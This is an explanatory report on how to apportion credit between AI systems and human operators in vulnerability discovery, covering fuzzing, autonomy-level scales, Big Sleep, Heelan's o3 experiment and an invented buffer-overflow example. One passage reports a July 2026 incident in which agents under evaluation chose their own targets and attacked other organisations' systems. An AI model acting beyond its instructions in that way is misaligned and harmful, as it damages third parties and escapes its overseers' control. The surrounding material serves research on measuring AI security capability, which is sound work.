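# Apportioning Credit Between AI Systems and Their Human Operators in Finding Software Vulnerabilities

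## The steps in finding a vulnerability, and who can do each

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owners do not want. A program that reveals its users' passwords when it receives a malformed request has a vulnerability, while one that prints dates in the wrong order has only a bug, because the error has no security impact. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, makes the same distinction in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), under which behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

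A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A proof of concept is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program that opens it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public, numbered entry for one disclosed vulnerability. Authorised organisations, often the software's own supplier, assign the numbers and publish the records so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A record may also include the name of whoever or whatever found the flaw.

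Companies and laboratories now announce vulnerabilities that an AI found. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) survey these claims in the preprint *SoK*. They observe that the reported work ranges from flagging suspicious code to delivering an accepted fix, and that the human contribution varies too.

The model is the trained language model alone, which takes in text and produces text. The harness (some sources call it a scaffold) is the software around the model that gives it tools, code, instructions, repeated attempts and checks. The system is the model together with its harness, and the operators are the people who set up, run or steer the system and handle its output. If somebody pastes a function into a model, the model alone can point out that the function lacks a check. It cannot compile the program, run it or observe a crash unless a harness passes its commands to a computer and returns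 the results. So "the model found a vulnerability" usually means that a system found it, with operators involved.

### Fuzzers and memory-error detectors

Automated bug-finding is much older than language models. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on generated inputs, mostly slightly malformed, and keeps the ones that cause a crash. To use LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a person first writes a fuzz target, a short function that passes an arbitrary string of bytes to the code under test. (Fuzzing engineers often call this function a harness, which is unrelated to the harness around a model.) The person also supplies sample inputs, such as a few small image files for a graphics library. The fuzzer then mutates the samples at random. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it to mutate further.

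This feedback can greatly reduce the number of guesses a fuzzer needs. LLVM's toy example is a function that crashes only when its input begins with the three characters "HI!". A random guess at three bytes has about one chance in 16.8 million of matching them. The fuzzer can find them one letter at a time, because an input that starts with H already reaches a new branch. In LLVM's example log, the last progress line before the crash is numbered 1,832.

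Many memory errors don't cause a crash. For example, a program may write a few bytes past the end of an array, damage something unimportant and keep running. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* makes such errors visible. A programmer compiles the software with extra checks, and at the first illegal memory access the software stops and prints the kind of error, the line of code and the place where the program allocated the memory. The checks typically halve the software's speed. According to LLVM, the tool produces no false alarms, which means that every error it reports is a real memory error, but not necessarily one an attacker could exploit.

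Static analysers reason about code without running it. They over-approximate what a program can do (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*), so some of their warnings concern situations that never arise.

### One invented overflow, from choice of target to report

Take an imaginary library, Larkpic, that reads pictures in a format of its own. Every file contains a caption, preceded by two bytes that give the caption's length, and ends with a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file that lets Larkpic reject damaged pictures. The format exists in an old and a new version. For new files the code checks that the caption fits into the 64 bytes of memory set aside for it. For old files nobody wrote that check:

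```
char caption[64];
int length = read_two_bytes(file);
read_bytes(file, caption, length);
```

If the length field holds 200 and 200 bytes follow, the program writes 136 bytes past the end of the array, overwriting whatever is stored there. This is a buffer overflow. Depending on what was stored there, the author of the picture may be able to crash the program or take control of it.

Someone first has to choose Larkpic as the target. A person might pick it because many photo programs include it and few people have ever read it. A fuzzer can't help with this, because it runs on whatever it is given. A script could rank projects by number of downloads, and a model could propose candidates and give reasons. The choice can be a large part of the achievement. In GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a researcher at the company's Security Lab describes a critical flaw he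 found in DjVuLibre, a library for an ageing document format. Ubuntu's document viewer shipped with DjVuLibre by default, but OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, left the library out of the build and so didn't fuzz it.

The next step is to build and run the software, which is dull work and easy to leave out of an announcement. Larkpic has to be compiled with AddressSanitizer. Fuzzing also requires a fuzz target, sample pictures and some way around the checksum, because a random change to a picture spoils its checksum and Larkpic rejects the file before the fuzzer reaches the caption code. LLVM recommends a special build with such obstacles removed. A person can do all of this, and so, at least in principle, can a system whose harness lets the model run commands, read the error messages and try again. Bajaj and colleagues list writing fuzz targets among the jobs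 for which they find agents effective (an agent is a system that plans its next action from the result of the last one). Skipping this step does harm, whoever was responsible for it. GitHub's researcher reports that more than one project in OSS-Fuzz fails to build and so isn't fuzzed, while its developers believe that Google is protecting them.

Say Larkpic has 40,000 lines of code, of which three matter. Narrowing the code means getting from 40,000 lines to something near those three. An experienced reviewer goes to the places where the program handles untrusted data, and would probably check the old-format reader, since old code gets less attention. Taint analysis, a kind of static analysis, traces attacker-controlled data through the program and lists where it ends up. A fuzzer doesn't narrow the code by itself, but its coverage report shows which code no input has reached, and a person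 can use the report to write new fuzz targets or add samples. If all the sample pictures are in the new format, the fuzzer may never enter the branch that contains the flaw. Real projects have similar gaps. GStreamer, a multimedia framework that Ubuntu uses to open media files, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years and, at the last count, had two active fuzzers that covered about 19% of its code. GitHub's researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024.

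A model can read Larkpic file by file and rank the files by how suspicious they look, or the operator can do the ranking and give the model only the code that reads the old format. The press release might be the same either way, although the model searched 40,000 lines in the first case and only a page that an expert had already marked as promising in the second.

The next step is to form a hypothesis, in this case that the caption length in old files has no upper limit, so a long caption overruns the array. A person can do this by reading the code. A static analyser with a suitable rule ("a length taken from a file controls a copy, with no comparison before it") flags the line, perhaps among dozens of harmless ones. The fuzzer skips this step and produces a crash, which a person or a model must then explain. A model can form the hypothesis without a harness if somebody shows it the function.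 But it can make an equally fluent, false claim about the new-format reader if the length check there is in a function that nobody included.

The proof shows which of these sentences is true. For Larkpic, the proof is a picture in the old format with 200 in the length field, a 200-letter caption and a correct checksum. Anyone who opens it with the AddressSanitizer build gets a report of an out-of-bounds write at the line in question. A person can make the file by hand. The fuzzer automatically saves the input that caused the crash, but if the crash came from the special build, someone still has to repair the checksum before ordinary copies of Larkpic will accept the file. A model alone can write a script that should produce the picture, and a system can also run the script and correct it if it fails.

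In all of these cases, AddressSanitizer determines whether the bug is real. Memory errors suit automation so well partly because a machine can easily check the answer this way. Bajaj and colleagues contrast them with logic flaws. A missing permission check doesn't cause a crash, so a tool can detect it only after a person, or possibly a model, has specified what the program is supposed to allow.

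Triage means sorting candidate findings into real, false, duplicate and unimportant ones. Suppose four pictures crash Larkpic. Two of them overrun the same caption array, a third only exhausts the computer's memory, and the fourth crashes only because the fuzz target called the library in a way that no real program does. That leaves roughly one finding. A script can group crashes by the line where they occur, and a model can read the reports and assess which ones matter, but the final judgement requires knowledge from outside the code, such as whether any widely used photo program still opens old-format pictures from strangers. Lbath and colleagues write that triage, proof and repair had remained the work of human experts because older tools produce so many false candidates. They place triage on the maintainer's side, after the report. In practice the finder can do much of it before reporting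 or leave it all to the maintainer, and announcements seldom make clear which.

The remaining step is to report the flaw. Linux Plumbers Conference's *syzbot automated kernel testing* lists the tasks for a person reporting an automatically discovered Linux kernel bug: look for duplicates, find the responsible maintainers, identify the affected version and configuration, write the report, send reminders, answer questions, and test the fix. According to the slides, this works only for someone with one or two bugs. For Larkpic, the operator writes privately to the maintainer, who by common practice has 90 days to release a fix before the details become public. The fix adds the missing comparison. The flaw receives a single CVE record, even if a dozen photo programs contain Larkpic, because the CVE Program permits only one number for products that are vulnerable through the same shared code.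 A model can draft the letter to the maintainer, but a person still has to take responsibility for it if the maintainer replies that the proof of concept does not work.

### Three questions inside "who found it?"

Suppose an operator chose Larkpic, built it, picked out the old-format reader and gave that one function to a model. The model pointed out the missing check. The operator then made the picture, confirmed the overflow and reported it. Who found the vulnerability?

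The question could be about public recognition, meaning whose name belongs in the record and who should get any reward. This is a matter of fairness and convention, and reasonable people might credit the operator, the model's developer, or both. Choosing a good target and dealing patiently with a maintainer can earn recognition, though neither involves spotting a flaw in code.

It could also be about the model's unassisted capability, meaning what it can do without expert hints, an expert-built harness or expert sorting of its output. The Larkpic story contains very little evidence on this. The model recognised a missing length check in a short function that an expert had already singled out. We don't know whether it would have found the same three lines among 40,000, or how many other functions it would have wrongly flagged.

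The question could instead be what a person can do with the model. The evidence for this is better, since this operator and model did find a zero-day together. But measuring what the model added would require knowing how the same operator does without it. The result also came from an expert, so it does not show what a beginner could do with the model. A beginner might have chosen the wrong library or believed a false alarm.

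The answers can change independently. If the operator instead types the name "Larkpic", goes home, and finds a working proof of concept the next morning, the record might well carry the same names as before, but the evidence about the system has changed completely. Researchers have built scales of autonomy levels to describe such changes. Even then, the evidence is about a system, which includes its harness. If an expert spent six months on the harness, some of the expert's skill contributed to the overnight result.

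### The precedent of fuzzers

Fuzzers raised the question of who deserves credit years before language models did, and people never settled on one answer. SecurityWeek, reporting early responses to a survey by the developer of the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, described fuzzers as omnipresent among the people who find serious vulnerabilities, but it still treated those people, mostly full-time professionals, as the finders. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017), which describes a service that runs fuzzers continuously, shared the credit among Google's "robot army", the volunteers who had integrated 47 projects into the service, and Google itself, announcing that "we've found" over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities.

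In the same year, syzbot, Google's robot for fuzzing operating-system kernels, got its own credit line. A kernel developer had asked whether he could name the robot in the "Reported-by" field of a fix, as a tag for tracking purposes. Vyukov (2017), in *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list, answered that he had added a request for this credit to the template for the robot's reports, which at the time also introduced their sender as "a dumb bot". A syzbot report from 2026 still includes the request. Because the credit began at least partly as a way to track fixes, a credit line of this kind is weak evidence of how much the machine did.

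Some practitioners refused recognition to the people as well. In Gentoo's *Why I stopped fuzzing research* (2020), a developer who had automated his own fuzzing wrote that anyone who finds security issues this way is "not a security researcher at all". He complained mostly that people with a compiler, a fuzzer and AddressSanitizer were filing flaws that others had already filed. The only explanation he could think of was that everyone was eager to be the discoverer of a CVE.

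By contrast, bugs may go unrecorded when nobody wants credit for them. *Re* (Potapenko, 2019), another mailing-list reply, quotes the developer Alex Gaynor, who had noticed that very few of the security bugs from OSS-Fuzz ever received a CVE record. Gaynor suspected this was because the records were hard to obtain, there were so many bugs, and no human reporter wanted a record "for 'credit' purposes". If he was right, the number of fuzzer-found vulnerabilities in the public records depended partly on how many people wanted credit for them.

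## Scales that grade autonomy by what is left to a person

Several researchers have tried to grade how much of the work a system did, which a credit line doesn't show. The most detailed attempt for vulnerability research is a preprint by Lbath and colleagues, which covers evidence up to November 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. They took the idea from SAE International, an engineering standards body that sorts driving automation into levels by how much of the driving is left to a person, from level 0, where the driver does all of it, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. The approach is older than self-driving cars. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

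Lbath and colleagues grade four tasks separately: discovering a vulnerability, validating a candidate (confirming or rejecting it, with a proof of concept if it is real), patching, and checking a patch. They leave out disclosure and deployment, which have no comparable way to check the result. A system can reach one of six levels on each task. The right-hand column below applies the levels to discovering the caption flaw in Larkpic, the invented picture library.

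| Level | What the system does | Larkpic |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task | The operator reads the code alone |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | A model suggests looking at how Larkpic reads old files, and the operator looks |
| A2 | Carries out the specific steps a person sets | The operator tells it to list every copy whose length comes from the file, then to look for a missing comparison |
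| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck | The operator compiles Larkpic first, or restarts the agent after it fails at the checksum |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target with no human intervention | The operator types "Larkpic" and goes home |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nobody mentions Larkpic |

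On a literal reading, a result stays at A3 rather than A4 if the operator compiles Larkpic before handing it to the agent, even if the agent then works alone all night.

### Correctness and evidence

Because a system that runs unattended but produces nonsense hasn't done the task, Lbath and colleagues pair each autonomy level with a correctness category based on precision, the share of reported findings that prove to be real. Whoever receives the findings, such as the maintainer or an independent reviewer, judges whether they are real. At C0, most findings are not real, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1, most are real, but each is still worth checking. At C2, findings are real as often as an expert's would be, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. C3 is expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

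The scale uses precision because someone can check every finding a system delivers, whereas nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed in real software. A third grade describes the evidence. E1 means only the system's builder has reported the result, E2 adds details that outsiders can check, such as named targets, advisories or logs, and E3 means an independent party has confirmed the result. C3 requires at least E2.

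Suppose a company gives its agent the names of 50 open-source libraries. The agent downloads, compiles and searches each one without help and delivers 100 reports, of which maintainers accept 62. This run is graded A4 at C1. The evidence is E1 if the company publishes only the totals and E2 if it lists the advisories. If maintainers had accepted 40 reports, the result would be C0 and the run would not count as A4, even though it was unattended. If they had accepted 92, it would be C2.

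In the previous section's example, the operator picked out Larkpic's old-format reader, showed it to a model and then made the malicious picture by hand. The model's autonomy there gets a much lower grade. Validation is A0, because the model had no part in it. Discovery is A2 at best, since the model did one narrow thing it was told to do. A strict grader might not count it as discovery, because the definition requires that nobody point the system to a candidate. One finding is also not enough evidence to set a level on its own.

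### Picking the target and checking the result

The scale counts the choice of target only at A5, which matters a great deal for credit. If the agent works alone once it has a target, the work is graded A4 whether an expert spent a month deciding that an ageing document library was both widely installed and badly tested, or somebody took the first name on a list. Lbath and colleagues restrict their four tasks to work whose individual results somebody can check, and a choice of target isn't right or wrong in the way that a reported flaw is. That restriction is reasonable for measuring the agent, but for dividing credit it leaves out work that may have decided whether there was anything to find.

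The second choice is that a person who checks the results afterwards does not lower the level. A car whose driver must watch the road all the time rightly gets one of the lower SAE levels, because nobody can undo a crash by reviewing it later. That reasoning does not apply here, since a reviewer can discard a false vulnerability report. Lbath and colleagues also need the check to measure correctness, so if checking lowered the level, the best-documented results would get the lowest grades.

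But an A4 result can still involve a lot of human labour. At a precision of 60%, somebody has to read 1,000 reports to find 600 real ones. The correctness category is meant as a rough proxy for this labour, and it works only if the count includes everything the system delivered. Suppose the company's staff discard 35 of its agent's 100 reports, none of them real, and maintainers accept 60 of the remaining 65. The maintainers see a precision of 92%, while the agent's own is 60%, so the same system is C2 by one count and C1 by the other.

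This has already affected a date in the preprint. The earliest A4 result, from June 2025, is based on reports by the security company XBOW, whose staff reviewed them before submission. Lbath and colleagues disclose this in an appendix and add that without this result A4 would date from August 2025.

### The levels from 2024 to 2026

Lbath and colleagues date each combination of level and category from the first source that shows both in the same system. In early 2024, models mostly did single steps inside pipelines that people had designed (A2), such as writing fuzz targets or drafting a fix for a scanner's alert. The first agents to plan the whole task (A3) appeared later that year and found zero-days that received CVE numbers. By May 2025, A3 had reached expert precision, with maintainers confirming or fixing 94% of the bugs reported by the agent RepoAudit.

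A4 followed in mid-2025, in June if one accepts the XBOW reports and in August if not. The August result came from an agentic system for Android apps, and 97% of the zero-days it reported were confirmed, so A4 reached C2 within two months at most. Patching reached A4 in October 2025. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reached A4 for discovery in April 2026.

The evidence for A5, the top grade on the scale, comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked other organisations' systems. The agents chose these targets themselves. Hugging Face, one of the organisations attacked, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, confirmed this independently, and the incident is graded A5 at C1 with E3 evidence. Lbath and colleagues add that similar events have since come to light with models from other laboratories, including Anthropic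 and Meta. Because OpenAI's agents acted outside anybody's instructions, the incident is poor evidence of how a company would use such agents on purpose, or of how many real findings they would produce if it did.

### How far the graders agree

AI models did most of the reading behind these dates. Lbath and colleagues collected about 53,000 sources. A small local model ranked those that looked relevant, and Anthropic's Claude models read 1,100 of them in full, proposed levels and settled most of the disagreements. The readers had to quote a sentence in support of each value, and a script found 99.6% of these quotations word for word in the sources. The matched quotations are therefore real, but they may not support the levels they accompany.

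Two of the human authors then checked the grades. The map has 16 cells, one for each combination of the four tasks and four degrees of access, which range from systems used only by their builder to open-weight models. The two authors graded the most recent state of each cell themselves and agreed with the pipeline on the autonomy level of only 10 cells. They wrote down their scoring preferences, and the pipeline rescored everything under those rules. In the second round, they agreed with the pipeline on the level of 107 of the 119 steps they kept, where a step is one dated grade in one cell.

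The improvement is real, but the second figure makes the pipeline look better than it is. By then the pipeline was following the authors' own rules, and the authors were reviewing its answers, which makes agreement easier than if they had to reach their own. The first figure is closer to a blind test, though it covers only 16 cells. Where the full pair of level and category differed in the second round, the difference was at most one level and one category. Even one level can matter, because the difference between A3 and A4 is whether a person helped.

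The two authors agreed on the level 88% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa corrects for matches expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual standards 0.83 is good, and it suggests that two people who have settled on the same rules can apply the scale consistently. It doesn't show that the rules are right or that the sources told the truth about who did what. Some of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's reports about its own models, and Anthropic's models helped to grade those reports. That is a reason to trust the authors' review more than the first scoring.

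### One model at two levels

Lbath and colleagues list two May 2026 results from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. They grade one result A3 and the other A4 for both discovery and validation, and they place both at C3.

The A3 entry cites Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to find flaws in important software, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The A4 entry cites the same update and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026). Lbath and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Mozilla's engineers were searching their own browser through their own pipeline, and a result stays at A3 when a person prepares the target. Mozilla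 wrote that it had found and fixed the bugs "with the help of Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models", which gives people the main credit.

If that is right, the A3 grade reflects how Mozilla used the model and is not evidence that the model needed Mozilla's engineers. A grade applies to a particular use of a system, so calling Mythos Preview "an A4 model" omits the use on which the grade was based.

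The C3 in both entries also calls for some caution. According to Anthropic, the model had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source projects that it rated high or critical, and reviewers had carefully assessed 1,752 of them and found 90.6% of those valid. Lbath and colleagues attribute these assessments to independent firms, but Anthropic did a small number itself and six outside firms did the rest. Only 62.4% of the assessed findings kept their high or critical rating.

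VulnCheck, a security vendor, later questioned a similar figure of 91.4% from Anthropic, because more of the publicly listed findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. A duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first, so this count doesn't refute the percentage. VulnCheck's stronger example involves curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of the five findings that the model reported in curl, the maintainer judged three to be false, one to be an ordinary bug and one to be a vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to overturn a rate based on 1,752, but they show that whether a finding counts as a vulnerability can depend on who judges it.

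### Help given and help needed

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the role of an agent's user. At level 1 the user is an "operator" (a narrower sense than in this report), who directs all the work and calls on the agent for support. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares planning and execution with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences while it leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, who only removes obstacles or signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer, whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

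Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, which puts it at a low level without making it less capable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same division with two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for how much autonomy its owners allow it. The first informs the second but doesn't determine it. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 illustrate why one might want both scales.

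Lbath and colleagues grade what a system has done on real software, so their levels are a better guide to what happened. But if a person was always present, an A3 grade doesn't distinguish an agent that needed a person from one that could have worked alone.

Feng and colleagues propose a test to separate the two, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, the user adds the kind of help an approver gives and the agent tries again. The user adds more help after each failure until the agent passes, and the least help it needed determines its level. Because this can take five rounds, they suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there. Applied to Larkpic, the test would show whether the agent needed the operator to single out the old-format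 reader. Their essay reports no results from the test.

Even this test would miss some of the human contribution, because the scheme defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which leaves out the people who built the harness.

### Grading depth instead of independence

Khurana and Jain (2025) present a framework called CLASP in *SoK: Measuring What Matters for Closed-Loop Security Agents*. They divide security work into five stages, from reconnaissance to checking a fix, and grade each from 1 to 5. At the exploitation stage, level 1 is naming a plausible vulnerability without triggering it, level 2 is a harmless proof of concept, and level 5 is control of the whole machine. They also grade six agent abilities, including planning, memory and tool use, and applied these rubrics to 21 published works.

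A picture that makes Larkpic overflow its array is level 2, whether an agent made it overnight or a person did most of the thinking. CLASP therefore records how far the work got and how sophisticated the agent's methods were, but little about who supplied the rest. It can still help with credit, because a profile of abilities suggests which part of a system was responsible for a result. Khurana and Jain report, for instance, that the five best agents all had above-average planning and reasoning. But this is a pattern across 21 works that differ in many respects. Removing one part and measuring the loss gives stronger evidence. They cite one such result, in which OpenRCA, an agent that diagnoses faults from logs, did worse without its reasoning steps.

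They also combine the grades into a single score by multiplying a measure of success by a measure of efficiency. For each ability, an agent below the level a task requires gets the ratio of the two levels, so planning at level 3 when the task needs 4 yields 0.75. The score falls exponentially as an agent exceeds the required level, and with the penalty they suggest for planning, one extra level halves it. A failed attempt scores zero, however efficient it was. The formula has no term for human work, so an agent helped by an expert could outscore one that worked alone.

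Even scales derived from the same source aren't interchangeable. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) also adapts the SAE levels into six grades, from 0 to 5, but assesses planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating separately. It concluded in June 2025 that most real systems were in the middle of its scale and that fully autonomous security AI was still an aspiration. Lbath and colleagues date their first A4 to the same month. These judgements are compatible, because level 4 in *Cybersecurity AI* covers the complete security assessment, whereas A4 requires only one task on one target. A reader who sees "level 4" in an announcement therefore needs to know which scale it comes from.

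### What a single grade hides

The levels are ranks and don't measure amounts of work. An agent is at A3 whether an operator restarts it once when it gets stuck or an expert rescues it every day for a week. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs no approval, although it sits a level lower.

A grade also doesn't reflect failures to find anything. If an agent searches 1,000 libraries, reports one flaw in each of ten and is right about nine, its precision is 90% and its grade is C2, whatever it missed in the other 990. Lbath and colleagues record how often a system delivers a result and, where a source reports it, how much the system misses, but they don't use either figure to assign the category.

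A grade for one task does not indicate the grade for another. Direct evidence from real software puts open-weight models at A4 for discovery but only A2 for patching. The map also shows the best result anyone has demonstrated, which may be far better than what a typical operator usually gets.

The autonomy level reflects the work done before the run least of all. Lbath and colleagues do count the harness when they record who has access to a system, so a system that puts a private harness around a public model counts as private. But the autonomy level is the same whether the harness took an afternoon or a year to build. It is also the same whether the operator's instruction was just the name "Larkpic" or included a paragraph on where such libraries usually go wrong, as long as the instruction did not point to the flaw itself.

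## Targets, hints and prompts supplied by people

If an operator types "find a vulnerability in Larkpic", the system has 40,000 lines to search. If the operator instead pastes in the function that reads old captions and asks whether the length could exceed the array, the system only has to answer a yes-or-no question. Most published cases fall between these two, and the prompt is often the best evidence of how much the operator already knew.

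Suppose Larkpic has 40 files, each with 25 functions of 40 lines, and a flaw can be any of 20 types, such as a buffer overflow or a missing permission check. A complete search then requires up to 20,000 checks, each for one type of flaw in one function. Each hint makes some of those checks unnecessary.

| What the operator supplies | Instruction for Larkpic | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| The project | "Find a vulnerability in Larkpic" | 20,000 |
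| A lead | "This recent change touched the code for old files. Look for related flaws" | Depends on how close the flaw is |
| One file | "Find a vulnerability, starting with the old-format reader" | 500 |
| One file and a flaw type | "Look for buffer overflows in the old-format reader" | 25 |
| One function | "Does this function have a vulnerability?" | 20 |
| One function and a description | "Could this length exceed the size of the array?" | 1 |

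Models don't work through a list like this, and some questions are much harder than others, so the figures are useful only for comparison. They show why a hint that looks small can help so much. Naming the file removes 97.5% of the questions, naming the flaw type removes 95%, and naming both leaves one question in 800.

Hints also suggest that there is a vulnerability to find. A randomly chosen function almost never contains one, but a person who asks a model about a single function usually has a reason for choosing it. A model that always reports a vulnerability will therefore do very well on such requests.

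Help during a run is harder to put in a table because it depends on what the run has already produced. An operator who sees the agent waste an hour on Larkpic's checksum can tell it to skip the checksum for now. This hint doesn't reveal where the flaw is, but it may determine whether the agent reaches it.

### Two leads for Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Google Project Zero (2024) describes its first published find, a flaw in the database engine SQLite. People chose SQLite because another team had recently found a less serious bug in it during a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each run, they put one change and its accompanying message in the prompt and asked the agent to look for related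 problems that might remain in the current code.

Security researchers call this variant analysis. It works because similar mistakes often occur near each other, and the team thought it suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

The change in the successful run was a large one to how SQLite handles conditions in queries on virtual tables (tables whose contents are supplied on demand by code). The agent, which used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a vague theory that some condition was handled wrongly. It tried to adapt the test that came with the change, but a module the test needed was missing. The agent then switched to a built-in virtual table, and SQLite crashed in a function the agent had not set out to examine. That function used a column number of -1, which stands for a row's identifier, as an array index. In a release build, SQLite would have written to memory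 before the start of the array.

Google Project Zero describes the flaw as only loosely related to the change, so the agent deserves some credit for finding it. The lead gave the agent a promising area of code to search and a test to modify, but no person knew the flaw was there. The team did not report how many changes it tried, so readers cannot tell how often such a lead results in a discovery. The operators also gave the agent a build with debugging checks enabled, and one of these checks made the program crash immediately on the bad array position.

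The team then investigated why fuzzing had missed the flaw. OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without the relevant virtual table, and another fuzz target contained an older copy of the function that didn't have the flaw. When the team ran the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop on a suitable build, it found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Even so, the team thought in 2024 that a fuzzer written for that target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

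Google's *A summer of security* credited Big Sleep with discovering another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, using information from Google's threat-intelligence group, which tracks attackers. According to Google, only attackers knew of the flaw. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported Google's claim that it had been able to predict that someone was about to use the flaw. Google Cloud credited the combination of the intelligence and the agent. MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists the finder as an analyst in Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

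How much the agent contributed depends on what the tip contained. At a minimum, a tip that somebody is preparing to attack SQLite shows that there is a flaw to find. This helps a lot, because the operators then know that "no vulnerability" is a wrong answer and can keep the agent running. A fuller tip might include part of the attack, which could narrow the search to a few functions. In Larkpic's case, a report that criminals were trading damaged pictures in the old format would give most of the benefit that the table shows for naming the file. The attackers had also found the flaw before either the analyst or the agent.

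### Heelan's 100 runs on selected kernel code

Google ran an agent with tools in both SQLite cases, whereas Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, used only a model. He had been reading ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a use-after-free in it by hand. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has released, which may by then hold something else. He wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 model could find the same flaw.

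He gave o3 the code for the command that contained the flaw, along with the functions it called, to a call depth of three. He added the code that receives requests and closes connections, for a total of about 3,300 lines. An automated tool could follow this rule, as he intended, but he chose a depth of three because the flaw could not be understood with less, so his knowledge of the flaw influenced the selection. His prompt explained how ksmbd is organised and what an attacker could reach, and told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws. It also urged o3 to report nothing rather than something false. He hadn't tested whether that helped, and compared his prompt to saying a prayer.

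He ran the prompt 100 times. o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and reported something false in 28. These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Then he gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But in the output of the other runs, he noticed a report of a flaw he hadn't known about. When a client logs off, ksmbd releases the record of the user's account, even though a second connection in the same session may still be using it. This flaw became CVE-2025-37899.

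The two hit rates give a rough idea of how much narrowing the code helps. If each run has a chance p of finding the flaw and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 8%, ten runs give a chance of about 57%. At 1%, the same chance takes 83 runs, each on almost four times as much code. The 1% rate is very uncertain, though, because it comes from one hit in 100 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 5%. Narrowing the code also saves reading, since someone has to go through the output, and Heelan put its ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

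One reader commented under the post that it was no surprise for o3 to find a flaw so similar to the benchmark. The comment is fair, because the selected code contained a known use-after-free, the prompt named that type of flaw, and the new flaw involved the same kind of record. The benchmark served as a lead, much like the code change in the first SQLite case, though here it was unintentional.

But Heelan's hints could not have identified the new flaw, because he had missed it himself. He knew that two connections can share a session, and had used this to trigger an earlier bug. o3's report also made him realise that his proposed fix for the known flaw was inadequate, because it left a short interval in which a second connection could still use the released memory. Heelan told o3 where to look and what type of flaw to look for, and o3 found one that he had overlooked in code he had studied.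 The case is good evidence of what an expert can do with a model, but weaker evidence of what o3 could have done with the whole kernel.

### Starting a model at every file

Deciding where to look can take most of an expert's time even when a model reads the code. Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Bugs Are Learning a Hard Truth* describes how Kat Traxler, a researcher at the security company Vectra, prepared for a contest in which competitors had to take control of well-known open-source programs over a network without logging in. The contest covered 20 projects, each with millions of lines of code. Static analysis gave her hundreds of warnings per project, and she asked Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to trace the suspicious values back to their sources. Gemini tended to dismiss leads and Claude tended to encourage them, so she decided herself which were worth pursuing. After weeks she had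 found several previously unknown security issues, but none qualified for the contest.

Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who led the company's technical account of Mythos Preview, found a way to avoid choosing which file to examine. Michael Lynch's write-up of a talk by Carlini, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, includes his script, which starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once for each file in the Linux kernel. The prompt presents the job as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players look for planted flaws. It gives the current file as a hint and asks for the most serious vulnerability. According to Thomas Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Carlini uses much the same script on browsers, databases and web applications, changing only the file name between runs.

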